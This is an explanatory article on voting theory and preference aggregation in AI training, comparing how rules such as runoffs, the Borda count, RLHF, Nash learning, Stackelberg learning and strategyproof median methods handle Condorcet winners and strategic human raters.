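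None of these votes is weakly dominated, because nobody votes for her last choice. Even w can win if ties go to w. Its three supporters vote for it, while the other six, who all rank it last, give two votes each to x, y and z. (Bag and colleagues describe an equilibrium for y with only one rater of each kind, in which the first two vote for y and the third for z. That doesn't work, because the second rater could elect z, her favourite, by switching to it. With three of each kind, it does.)

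The raters fail to coordinate. Each may know that x is the Condorcet winner but have no reason to vote for it, given how she expects the others to vote. Under weakest-link voting, the prospect of later rounds gives her a reason.

Bag and colleagues prove that if a one-ballot rule meets two conditions, then for some preferences with a Condorcet winner, an equilibrium in undominated votes elects another candidate. The first condition, scale invariance, is that copying every rater and her ballot the same number of times never changes the winner. The second, responsiveness, is roughly that for any rater and any two candidates, there is some set of ballots from the others for which her ranking of the two decides which of them wins. The full definition of responsiveness adds clauses for approval voting and for rules such as Copeland's. Plurality, the Borda count, veto voting, approval voting, instant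 runoff, Copeland's rule and Simpson's rule all meet both conditions, provided that the number of raters is at least one less than the number of candidates.

If a rule is responsive, an honest ballot is never weakly dominated, because ranking any two candidates falsely could give the voter a worse outcome than honesty would. The proof then splits into cases based on how the rule treats honest ballots.

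Some rules, such as plurality and instant runoff, can fail to elect the Condorcet winner even when everyone votes honestly. To show that such a rule loses the guarantee, it is enough to take an example of this failure and copy the raters until no single ballot can change the result. This works if the original result didn't depend on a tie, since copying would preserve the tie. If the 21 raters from the first section are tripled to 63 and all vote honestly, plurality still elects A, and the Borda count and instant runoff still elect B, instead of the Condorcet winner C. No rater can change any of these results alone.

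Copeland's and Simpson's rules need a different argument, because they always elect the Condorcet winner from honest ballots. Here is a version with nine raters:

| Number of raters | True ranking | Ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| 3 | B, A, C | B, A, C |
| 3 | C, A, B | C, A, B |

A is the Condorcet winner by the voters' true preferences, beating both B and C by six to three. But six of the nine ballots put B first, so B looks like the Condorcet winner and the rule elects it. If one of those six voters changes her ballot, five of the nine still put B first, so B still wins.

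The ballots of the three raters who prefer A are not weakly dominated, so these raters are not necessarily voting foolishly. Suppose instead that four of the other raters submitted B, C, A and four submitted C, A, B. A rater who then submitted A, B, C would complete a majority cycle, and if ties go to C, she would get her last choice. By putting B first, she would get her second choice. A rater can therefore have a reason to put B first, and once enough raters do so, no single rater can change the result. Copeland's rule elects the Condorcet winner of the ballots, which here is not the Condorcet winner of the raters' true preferences.

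The theorem shows that a bad equilibrium exists, but the same rules also have good equilibria, such as all nine raters voting for x under plurality. The proof does not establish which one a real group would reach. The bad equilibria also depend on raters acting separately. In the Copeland example, six raters prefer A to B and could elect A if they agreed on their ballots, as the members of a committee might. People who label responses for a developer usually have no way to coordinate like this.

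The theorem also doesn't cover every one-ballot method. Bag and colleagues acknowledge that using arbitrary mechanisms instead of ordinary voting rules can make the Condorcet winner the result in Nash equilibrium. Such mechanisms are often abstract, and asking ordinary raters to use one seems unrealistic.

One-ballot rules also differ in how often raters can gain by lying. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* uses computer simulations to estimate how often honest voting is a core equilibrium, in which no group of voters can gain by changing their ballots together. Instant runoff was the least vulnerable to strategic voting of the eight rules in the study, while the Borda count and approval voting were among the most vulnerable. Low vulnerability is useful to a developer who can collect ballots only once, but it doesn't guarantee that the majority's choice wins. In the example with 63 raters,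 instant runoff elects B instead of C even though the ballots are honest.

### Removing several candidates at once

Fresh ballots alone don't solve the problem. Plurality runoff uses two rounds of voting. Each rater names one candidate in the first, and the top two go through to a second ballot. Bag and colleagues prove that it can fail to elect the Condorcet winner, and the failure can be severe, as in this equilibrium with eleven raters:

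| Number of raters | Ranking, best to worst | First-round vote |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, D, B, C | B |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | C |
| 3 | C, D, B, A | D |

Eight of the eleven raters rank A first, but it gets no votes. B and C reach the final with four votes each, and B wins by eight votes to three.

The eight raters have a reason to keep voting as they do. No single vote can bring A into the final, so each rater can only affect which other candidates get there. If a rater in the top row switched from B to D, the final would be between C and D, and C, her last choice, would win. If a rater in the middle row switched from C to D, the final would be between B and D, and D, her last choice, would win.

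Under weakest-link voting, A would be eliminated alone, and everyone could predict which of the other three would win. Eight raters would prefer A to that winner, whichever it was, and would vote to keep A. In the runoff, A is eliminated together with another candidate, and the winner depends on which one. B wins if D is eliminated with A, D wins if C is, and C wins if B is. A rater who wants A may still have a good reason to use her vote to choose among these results.

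The exhaustive ballot, which the Olympic vote followed, is weakest-link voting except that it stops as soon as one candidate has a majority. The early stop looks like a harmless way to save time, and yet it breaks the guarantee. Suppose nine raters vote as follows in the first round:

| Number of raters | Ranking, best to worst | First-round vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | x, y, z | x |
| 3 | y, z, x | z |
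| 3 | x, z, y | z |

With six votes, z wins immediately, although six raters rank x first. If one of z's voters switches, z still has five of the nine votes. Nobody's vote is weakly dominated either. A rater in the bottom row may fear that x is about to be eliminated and that y, her last choice, would then beat z in the final. Giving z a majority now would prevent that.

Without the early stop, the same votes would have eliminated only y, which received none, and x would then have beaten z in the final by six votes to three. Stopping early removes x and y together, before x's supporters can vote again. Bag and colleagues recommend changing both rules to one-by-one elimination where possible, which for the exhaustive ballot only means dropping the early stop.

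A rule can remove several candidates at once and still keep the guarantee. Under the successive procedure, accepting one candidate removes all the others, and strategic raters still elect the Condorcet winner. It differs from plurality runoff and the exhaustive ballot in that raters choose between two options, each with one predictable result. Under those two rules, raters choose among three or more candidates, and a single round can remove the Condorcet winner in several ways that lead to different final winners.

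If there is no Condorcet winner, a runoff may elect a candidate outside the top cycle. In another of Bag and colleagues' examples, five raters disagree about a, b and c, which form a cycle, but all prefer any of these three to d and e. In the first round of a plurality runoff, three vote for d and two for e. No rater can bring a, b or c into the final by changing only their own vote, and d wins the final. Plurality has the same weakness, because if all five vote for d, it wins and no single rater can change the result.

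### Counting in rounds without voting again

Instant runoff removes candidates one at a time, at least until someone has a majority, so its main defect is that raters vote only once. Continuing the eliminations past a majority doesn't restore the guarantee, because the theorem on one-ballot rules covers both versions.

A ranking stops a rater from supporting one candidate in the first round and another in the second, but removing that limit is not enough to restore the guarantee. In a one-ballot version of weakest-link voting without this limit, each rater submits a complete plan, which names the candidate she would vote for in every possible group of two or more. With four candidates, there are 11 such groups. A computer then runs the rounds from these plans. Raters have all the freedom of weakest-link voting except the chance to vote again, but Bag and colleagues find that this rule can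 also miss the Condorcet winner.

The nine raters from the plurality example show how. Suppose every rater's plan names her favourite in each group, and w goes out first when it ties for last place. In the first round, y, z and w get three votes each, while x gets none and goes out. The next round is a three-way tie, so w goes out, and z beats y in the final by six votes to three. No single rater can save x, since one vote would still leave it in last place, and none can get a result she prefers by changing her vote in the later rounds.

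If raters voted again each round, these votes would fail the dominance test. We could then assume that later votes would be sensible, so the six who prefer x to z could foresee that z would win if x were eliminated, and they would have reason to protect x. With a single ballot, the test has to allow for every plan the others might have submitted, including foolish ones. A rater who likes y best can't rule out plans under which y would win once x was gone, so naming y in the first round may turn out to be right.

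If a developer collected complete plans, raters would not have to return for every round, but the developer would lose the guarantee that the rounds are meant to provide.

In the table below, "yes" under strategic voting means that every Markov equilibrium elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, and "no" means that some equilibrium in undominated votes elects another candidate.

| Rule | Fresh ballots? | Condorcet consistent under sincere voting? | Condorcet consistent under strategic voting? |
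|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link voting | Every round | No | Yes |
| One-by-one elimination by approvals | Every round | No | Yes |
| One-by-one elimination by Borda, Copeland or Simpson score | Every round | Yes | Yes |
| One-by-one elimination by vetoes | Every round | No | No |
| Pairwise votes along a fixed agenda | Every vote | Yes | Yes |
| Successive procedure | Every vote | No | Yes |
| Exhaustive ballot | Every round | No | No |
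| Plurality runoff | Once, for the final | No | No |
| Instant runoff | No | No | No |
| One-ballot weakest link | No | No | No |
| Plurality, Borda count, veto voting, approval voting | No | No | No |
| Copeland's rule, Simpson's rule | No | Yes | No |

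## How do the pairwise and ranking methods used to train models compare?

Developers who train a model on human feedback seldom ask raters to vote again on the same responses. They collect labels, pool them and fit a reward model to them. Standard RLHF is therefore a one-ballot rule, and it lacks the guarantee that one-by-one elimination provides. It most closely resembles the Borda count.

### Why RLHF ranks responses by Borda count

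Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved the connection in *Distributional Preference Learning*, which they presented at a conference in 2024. Suppose raters compare every pair of responses to a prompt equally often, and the reward model can give each response any score. Write $p_{ij}$ for the share of raters who prefer response i to response j, and $r_i$ for the score of i. When the Bradley–Terry scores fit the labels as well as possible, a small change in any one score no longer helps, which gives one equation for each response i:

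$$\sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij} = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

The left side adds up i's share of the votes against each opponent, which is its Borda count divided by the number of raters. The right side is the total the fitted scores predict. The best fit matches each response's total but may not match the vote shares in individual pairs. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted total, because it is predicted to do better against every shared opponent and to win more than half the votes against the lower-scoring response. Ranking the responses by reward therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

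Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate the consequence with five people who rank three colours:

| Number of people | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | red, green, blue |
| 3 | blue, red, green |

Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, although three of the five people prefer blue to both other colours. Solving the equations above gives red a score about 0.3 higher than blue's, so the fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do. The error arises because the same scores must also fit the comparisons with green, and all five people prefer red to green while only three prefer blue to green. If the choice were only between red and blue, blue's score would be about 0.4 higher than red's.

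The same paper reports a test on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, with 2,048 simulated labels. After RLHF, the model chose red almost every time when all three colours were available, and blue almost every time when green was unavailable. The test used one prompt and three one-word answers. In ordinary training, the penalty for drifting from the original model would also make the result less extreme.

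The Borda result depends on balanced comparisons. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a cycle in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If the developer collects no labels for A against C, A ranks first. Without labels for A against B, B ranks first, and without labels for B against C, C ranks first. Whoever chooses the pairs can make any of the three win, much like someone who sets the agenda for a series of pairwise votes.

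### Burying a rival with pairwise labels

Strategic raters can exploit the Borda count without any control over the pairs. Take two copies of each rater from the earlier three-voter example. The Condorcet winner is still x, which beats each of the others by four votes to two. The two raters who favour z now bury x:

| Number of raters | True ranking | Ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | y, x, z, w | y, x, z, w |
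| 1 | z, x, y, w | z, y, w, x |
| 1 | z, x, y, w | z, w, y, x |
| 2 | w, x, z, y | w, x, z, y |

The false ballots change the Borda totals as follows:

| Ballots | x | z | y | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| With two false ballots | 8 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

So z wins, although four of the six raters prefer x to z. The two raters need to coordinate somewhat. If only one lies, x falls to 10 points and ties with z. If both submit the ranking z, y, w, x, then y also reaches 10 points and ties with z, so they have to divide the points they take from x between y and w.

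If the developer splits the six raters' rankings into pairs, the result is 36 labels, five of which are false. Four of these place y or w above x, and the fifth places w above y. None involves z, so a developer who suspected favouritism towards z and checked every label about z would find no false ones.

### Is RLHF Condorcet consistent in practice?

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well if it lacks such basic properties. They answer that it does elect the Condorcet winner under plausible conditions, namely when exactly one rater labels each pair of responses to a prompt. Different raters may judge different pairs, and the labels may form a cycle.

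Under these conditions, each $p_{ij}$ is either 0 or 1, so a response's Borda count is the number of comparisons it wins. A response that wins all its comparisons has the highest count and therefore the highest reward.

The conditions are plausible for much training data. A second rater for each pair would double the cost of labeling, and Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of a procedure in which one labeler ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. But this evidence does not include a count of how many labels each pair receives.

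A larger difficulty is that the theorem's "Condorcet winner" is the response that wins in the recorded labels, which may not be the one most raters prefer. Suppose a developer asks one person from the colour example about each pair, chosen independently at random for each pair. Blue wins both of its comparisons with probability 3/5 × 3/5, or 36%. Red always beats green and beats blue 40% of the time, so it wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle. The conditions hold throughout, yet blue, the majority's choice, wins both of its comparisons less often than red does.

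If one person ranks all three colours instead, as in OpenAI's procedure, the Condorcet winner of the labels is that person's favourite, which is blue 60% of the time. For that prompt, considered by itself, the rater is a dictator in the sense of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

Strategic labels meet the conditions as easily as honest ones, because the conditions limit only the number of labels. A false label may even do more damage, since no other rater can outvote it. Suppose each pair of x, y, z and w has one rater, and every label agrees with the true majority. Then x wins three comparisons, z two, y one and w none. If the rater comparing x and y supports z and falsely marks y as better, x, y and z tie with two wins each.

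For developers who collect several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing those labels with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. The rewards then rank options by their number of majority wins, as Copeland's rule does, and blue wins the colour example. They call this method Copeland RLHF and acknowledge that it needs far more raters and data. They describe the consistency of standard RLHF as "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labels.

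Copeland RLHF elects the Condorcet winner when the labels are honest, but the two false ballots in the six-rater example change its result too. With those ballots, z has two majority wins and every other candidate has only one, so z wins.

### When rewards depend on features

The results so far apply to reward models that can give any response any score. A real reward model has to score responses that no rater has seen, so it works from their features. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest such case, which they call linear social choice, where each response has a list of numerical features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. A neural reward model fits this case if its internal features stay fixed and training changes only the final weights.

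This restriction creates a fault that the Borda count does not have. Even if every rater prefers one response to another, the fitted reward may rank the two in the opposite order. The proof uses two nearly identical responses, c and c′, where c′ is slightly lower on the first feature and slightly higher on the second. One group of raters prefers c′ because it values the second feature enough, and the other because it dislikes the first. But the weights depend mostly on labels about other responses, which differ from each other much more. The fit gives the first feature a positive weight and the second too little weight to make up for it, so c scores higher than c′ even though every rater prefers c′.

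Ge and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model and a broad family of similar fitting methods can rank a pair of responses against the unanimous view. These methods also lack pairwise majority consistency, which requires a rule to reproduce the majority's ranking whenever the majority preferences form a consistent ranking that some set of weights can produce. Fitting the weights to majority verdicts restores this consistency, but the resulting rule can still rank a pair against the unanimous view, as can any linear rule that uses only the winner of each majority contest.

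Their solution is a rule called Leximax Copeland subject to PO, where PO stands for Pareto optimality. It considers only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these, it picks the ranking with the best Copeland scores, comparing them from first place down. The rule satisfies pairwise majority consistency, and it puts a response first if more than half the raters do.

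That is weaker than Condorcet consistency, which may be impossible to achieve with linear rewards. For example, suppose the features of three responses place them at the corners of a triangle, with a fourth response, M, at the centre. M's reward is always the average of the other three, so it can never be higher than all of them. If three raters each rank a different corner first and M second, M is the Condorcet winner because it beats every corner by two votes to one, but no linear reward can put it first. This problem seems most likely to affect compromise answers, which many raters like but few like best.

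### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, does not use a reward model. The developer trains a model to predict which of two responses raters prefer, and then sets up a game between two language models. The objective of each is to produce responses that raters would prefer to the other's. The goal of training is to reach a Nash equilibrium of this game.

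Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that dates from the 1960s. It returns a probability for each candidate instead of a single winner. Write $M_{ij}$ for the number of raters who prefer i to j minus the number who prefer j to i. A lottery that chooses each candidate i with probability $\pi_i$ is maximal if, for every other lottery $\pi'$,

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \pi_i \, M_{ij} \, \pi'_j \;\geq\; 0$$

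No other lottery beats a maximal lottery on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it a probability of one. In an evenly balanced three-way cycle, it gives each candidate one third. The Gemma experiments came close to both results. The model trained to imitate a maximal lottery chose blue almost every time in the colour example, with or without green, and chose each colour about a third of the time in a cycle. In the same cycle, RLHF produced a model that always chose green. The three colours have equal Borda counts there, so chance variation in training determines which one the model chooses.

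Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give more general results for contests without ties, when the penalty for drifting from the original model is negligible. The equilibrium consists of a single response if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise it mixes at least three responses, all from the top cycle, though it may leave out some of that cycle's members. In one of their examples, four responses form a cycle, but the equilibrium gives three of them a probability of one third each and the fourth a probability of zero.

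Liu and colleagues see the mixing as a way to preserve minority views, but when there is a Condorcet winner, the model always gives that response and minority views get no share. Even in a cycle, the shares need not match the sizes of the groups. Suppose 40% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Under a formula from Pásztor and colleagues, the model answers A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. B appears less often than C, although more raters rank it first. Pásztor and colleagues also point out that a model that answers at random may be unsuitable where users need consistency.

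### Stackelberg learning

In their own method, the two players move in turn. A Leader gives a response, and a Follower sees it and gives another that raters would prefer. One language model can play both parts, with an added instruction to improve the previous answer when it acts as the Follower.

Because the Follower always finds the strongest reply, the Leader's best choice is the response that does best against its strongest opponent. Without penalties for drifting from the original model, this is Simpson's rule. The Leader therefore chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one, and the Follower can do no better than repeat it. In the cycle with groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, the Leader chooses A, which gets 40% support against its strongest opponent, and the Follower replies with C.

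Simpson's rule can pick a response that a majority of raters rank last, which maximal lotteries never do. Suppose nine raters split equally among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Four of them also put a fourth response, D, above all three, and the other five put it below them. D loses every contest by five votes to four, but A, B and C each lose one contest by six to three. Simpson's rule picks D because its worst defeat is the narrowest. A maximal lottery would choose among A, B and C.

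The Leader-Follower method has a practical advantage when a user can reject an answer and ask for another. In an evenly balanced cycle of three answers, three draws from a Nash-trained model include the user's favourite about 70% of the time. A Leader's answer followed by two replies from the Follower always includes it, because together they cover the whole cycle.

Pásztor and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, using preferences estimated from 11,826 annotated dialogues. The Leader's answers were about as good as a Nash-trained model's. The Follower's revisions beat the Nash-trained model's answers 59% of the time and the Leader's 60% of the time. A preference model judged these comparisons, so the results don't directly show what people would have preferred.

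### False labels under the alternatives

If all raters report honestly, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | When there is a Condorcet winner | In an evenly balanced three-way cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF, many raters for each pair | May choose another response | Scores tie, and chance in training decides |
| Standard RLHF, one rater for each pair | Chooses the winner of the recorded labels, if they have one | Depends on who labels which pair |
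| Copeland RLHF | Chooses it | Scores tie |
| Leximax Copeland with linear rewards | Chooses it if a majority ranks it first, but otherwise may be unable to | Scores tie |
| Nash learning | Chooses it | Chooses each response a third of the time |
| Stackelberg learning, Leader | Chooses it | Any of the three is equally good |

The theorems behind these entries apply to the preferences that raters report and don't establish whether those reports are true. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers only deterministic rules, so it doesn't settle whether raters can gain by lying under Nash learning, but the six-rater example shows that they can.

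With honest ballots, the maximal lottery chooses x with certainty. Suppose the two raters who favour z both submit z, y, x, w, which moves x down one place. A majority of ballots now rank y above x, while majorities still rank x above z and z above y. These majorities form a cycle with equal margins, so x, y and z each get a probability of one third. Instead of being certain to get their second choice, the two raters now have equal chances of getting their first, second or third. They gain if they value x less than the midpoint between z and y. This lie is simpler than the one they needed under the Borda count, because both can submit the same ballot.

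Raters can also get stuck on a false consensus, as in the earlier Copeland example with nine raters. A is the true Condorcet winner in that example, but Copeland RLHF, Nash learning and the Stackelberg Leader would all choose B from those ballots. None of these methods gives raters a later vote to look ahead to. Some training methods aim instead to make honest labels each rater's best choice, but they have their own drawbacks.

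### How much average utility does each method lose?

A developer might want to make users as well off as possible on average, rather than elect the majority's choice. If a small majority slightly prefers one response and a large minority strongly prefers another, the second may leave people better off on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how far different methods fall short of this goal. They assume that each user assigns each response a value between 0 and 1, called its utility. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any available policy could achieve to the average utility that the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that the method may deliver only half the average utility that was possible.

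In their model, users answer honestly but with some noise. Each user's choices follow her own Bradley–Terry model, where a response's score is her utility for it multiplied by a number β. The higher β is, the more consistently users choose the response they value more. With β = 5, a user who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99% of the time. If the values differ by only 0.1, she picks the one she values more 62% of the time.

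Even unlimited data from such users may not be enough to identify the best response. Suppose one user in five values response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other users value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. With β = 5, a wins almost exactly half its comparisons, and so does every other response. The labels therefore don't show that a is better, although its average utility is 0.2 and that of the others is 0.08. They understate the strength of the minority's preference because a user can hardly pick a response more than 99% of the time, however much she values it.

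Gölz and colleagues extend this example to a general limit. If each user supplies one label and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.5 for β = 5. If users supply several labels each, the limit still applies to any rule that gives little probability to a response that loses every majority contest. Maximal lotteries reach the limit exactly, so they always deliver at least 39% of the best possible average when β = 5. For the Borda count, the distortion can be higher than the limit but never higher than its square, which is about 6.4. When β is large, the Borda count's worst case is at least about twice as bad as that of maximal lotteries.

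The Borda count does worse here, which is perhaps surprising because its defenders value it for taking the size of each majority into account. But these are worst cases, and they don't show which method does better in a typical case.

The gap widens when the trained model has to stay close to the original. Nash learning keeps the same bound, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β, because a response's reward depends on which other responses it was compared with. In one example, raters nearly always compare responses a and b with a third response, c, which the original model hardly ever produces. Both usually lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because a tiny group loves it, so b gets the higher reward. Since the trained model cannot move far towards c, training favours b over a, although a has a far higher average utility. If the developer selects the two responses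 in each pair together instead of independently, the distortion of RLHF may have no limit.

The same results apply to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. They are also relevant to Chatbot Arena, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to its visitors' votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. Gölz and colleagues warn that its top-ranked model could be much less useful to the average visitor than another model on the list.

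All these bounds assume that users label honestly and choose less consistently when their preferences are weak, which is the only reason labels reveal something about the strength of preferences. If every user always picked the response she valued more, the distortion of the Borda count and of every Condorcet consistent rule would be infinite in the worst case. A strategic rater has little reason to label inconsistently, since consistent labels help her side more. If everyone in the example with β = 5 always picked the response they preferred, response a would lose each comparison by four votes to one, even though its average utility is two and a half times that of any other response.

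## Can honest reporting be made each rater's best strategy?

A developer can make honesty each rater's best strategy, but usually has to ignore much of what the raters report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* analyzes this tradeoff in RLHF. As in linear social choice, every response has d numerical features. Each of the k raters has her own weight for each feature, and her utility for a response is the weighted sum of its features. The developer wants the policy (the trained model's way of choosing responses) with the highest average utility across raters. Each rater labels n pairs of responses chosen by the developer, and her labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.

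A rater lies by adopting false weights and labelling as someone with those weights would. A method is strategyproof if a rater's expected utility is highest when she labels from her true weights, whatever labels the others give. The definition excludes raters who form an honest label and then flip it, because they might only be correcting a mistake.

Under this model, a rater can exaggerate her preference just by labeling more consistently. If two responses differ by one unit of a single feature, a rater whose weight on that feature is 1 picks the response with more of it about 73% of the time, while a rater with a weight of 10 picks it more than 99.99% of the time.

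### How one rater can ruin the result

Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method, estimates each rater's weights separately and looks for the policy with the highest average utility, allowing for errors in the estimates. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proves that one strategic rater can destroy almost all of that utility. Here is a simplified version of the proof's example, with ten raters and two responses:

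| Response | Accuracy | Humour | Bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

Nine raters care only about accuracy and the tenth cares only about humour, all with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about bullet points. With honest labels, response a wins with a total utility of 9, against 0.01 for response b. Suppose the method accepts weights of up to 10, and the tenth rater labels as if she cared only about bullet points, with a weight of 10. Response b then wins because its total utility appears to be 10. The raters' true total utility falls from 9 to 0.01, all of which goes to the tenth rater.

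A lower cap on weights would stop this lie, but the developer could then no longer recognise raters who really care strongly about something.

Another existing method, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the utility of the worst-off rater, which gives raters a reason to appear badly off. Suppose response a has 0.5 units of each of two features, and b has 0.75 units of the first and none of the second. Rater 1 cares only about the first feature, with a weight of 1, and rater 2 has a weight of 0.5 on each. With honest labels, a wins because it gives both raters 0.5, while b would give rater 2 only 0.375. If rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, with a weight of −1, then a appears worth nothing to her. The method switches to b, and her true utility rises to 0.75.

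### How much average utility does strategyproofness cost?

Without further assumptions, strategyproofness can cost nearly everything. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proves that if utilities lie between 0 and 1, the average utility under any strategyproof method can fall short of the best possible by at least

$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

With k raters, such a method achieves at most 1/k of the best average in the worst case, or a tenth with ten raters. Collecting more labels doesn't raise this limit, because it holds even if the developer learns every rater's weights exactly.

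The proof constructs a voting rule from an RLHF method. It gives each candidate its own feature, so a rater can assign the candidates any utilities. It then converts each rater's ranking into utilities of 1 for her first choice, slightly less than 1 for her second and almost 0 for the rest. If the RLHF method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic strategyproof voting rule either has a dictator or never elects more than two different candidates.

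Suppose one of k raters is a dictator, meaning that her favourite always wins. If everyone else ranks her favourite last and her second choice first, her favourite wins with an average utility of 1/k, although her second choice would give nearly 1. If instead only two candidates can ever win, all the raters may rank both near the bottom, and almost all the possible utility is lost.

Leaving the result partly to chance doesn't remove the limit. Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over rules of these two kinds. Such a lottery can miss a good compromise, as the earlier example with three raters and four candidates shows. The raters' favourites are y, z and w, and all three rank x second. Suppose each rater values her favourite at 1, x at 0.9 and the other two at 0. Electing x gives an average of 0.9. Electing the favourite of a randomly chosen rater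 gives an average of 1/3, and x never wins. A majority vote between x and one fixed opponent would elect x here, but in another group the compromise might be a different candidate. With enough candidates, every lottery over fixed pairs has at least one candidate it almost never elects, even when that candidate is the compromise.

### Taking the median of raters' weights

To avoid this limit, *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* restricts the problem and proposes a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's labels most probable. The method has five steps:

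1. Estimate each rater's weights from her own labels.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a confidence set, which contains all the weights that are reasonably consistent with her labels.
3. Pick one set of weights from each rater's confidence set and take the median for each feature separately. Do this for every possible combination of picks.
4. Score each policy by its expected reward under whichever of these medians is worst for it.
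5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The fourth step, the pessimistic one, guards against policies that look good only because the developer has too few labels to judge them.

The method uses medians because a rater cannot pull the median closer to her true preference by exaggerating. Suppose the raters' weights on a feature are −2, −1 and 1. The mean is about −0.7 and the median is −1, so on either measure the model should show less of the feature. If the third rater claims a weight of 10, the mean rises to about 2.3, and a model using the mean would add the feature. The median stays at −1, and no report from her can raise it. If she reported −5, the median would move to −2, further from what she wants.

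This protects the result only if the model can adjust each feature independently. Formally, the average feature values that policies can achieve must form a hyperrectangle, a box in any number of dimensions. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if its median weight is positive and to its minimum if that weight is negative. Because only the sign of the median matters, each feature is decided by a majority vote between more and less, and no rater gains by lying in such a vote.

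When features compete, a rater can exploit the medians. Suppose the model must choose between a response with one unit of detail and no caution, and a response with one unit of caution and no detail:

| Rater | Weight on detail | Weight on caution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |

The median weights are 2 for detail and 3 for caution, so the cautious response wins. If rater 1 claims a weight of 4 on detail, the median for detail rises to 4 and the detailed response wins. Her utility rises from 1 to 2, while total utility falls from 10 to 7. The box assumption is strong because real responses often involve such trade-offs. A short answer, for example, has room for only limited detail.

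### What more raters and more labels achieve

If raters could state their weights directly, the median method would be exactly strategyproof under the box assumption. With labels, it is only approximately strategyproof, because chance errors can flip the estimated sign of a small weight, and a rater can guard against this by exaggerating. The most she can gain by lying is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring logarithms, so four times as many labels halve the limit. The limit also depends on how well the pairs she labels cover the features of every policy the model might end up with. She can't influence this because the developer chooses the pairs.

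Exaggeration in a rater's true direction does little harm here. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proves the same bound on the loss of average utility whether raters are honest or overstate weights without changing their signs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{loss} \;\leq\; C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; C\,\kappa\,k\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where C is a constant and κ is larger when the labelled pairs cover the best policy's features poorly. The first term is the cost of using the median instead of the mean, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second comes from errors in estimating the weights. It shrinks with more labels per rater but grows with the number of raters. If the developer doubles the number of raters, each of them has to supply about four times as many labels to keep the second term the same, or about eight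 times as many labels in total.

According to the paper, the method therefore approaches the best policy as the numbers of raters and labels grow, provided the number of labels grows fast enough. But the proof of the first term works only if the median and mean of the raters' weights agree in a large population. Suppose 60% of raters give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 40% give it −1. The median is 0.1, so the method maximises the feature. The mean is −0.34, so minimising the feature would maximise average utility. Adding raters makes the median more certain to have the wrong sign. This error arises because the method ignores how strongly each side feels, which also protects it from exaggeration.

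### Voting query by query

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a larger family of strategyproof methods by looking at what a finished model does for each person. They set aside the problem of estimating weights from labels and assume that each query offers two responses. For query z, let $\alpha_z$ be the features of the first response minus those of the second, and let $p_z$ be the probability that the model gives the first. The model's impact is the average over queries

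$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\alpha_z\left(p_z - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

A model's impact is how much more or less of each feature users receive than they would from a model that answers by tossing a coin. If a model delivers 0.3 units more detail than the coin-tossing model and a rater's weight on detail is 2, she gains 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. A rater's total welfare is the sum of such products over all features. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the impacts a model can achieve form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Finding the model with the highest average welfare is therefore a standard linear optimisation problem.

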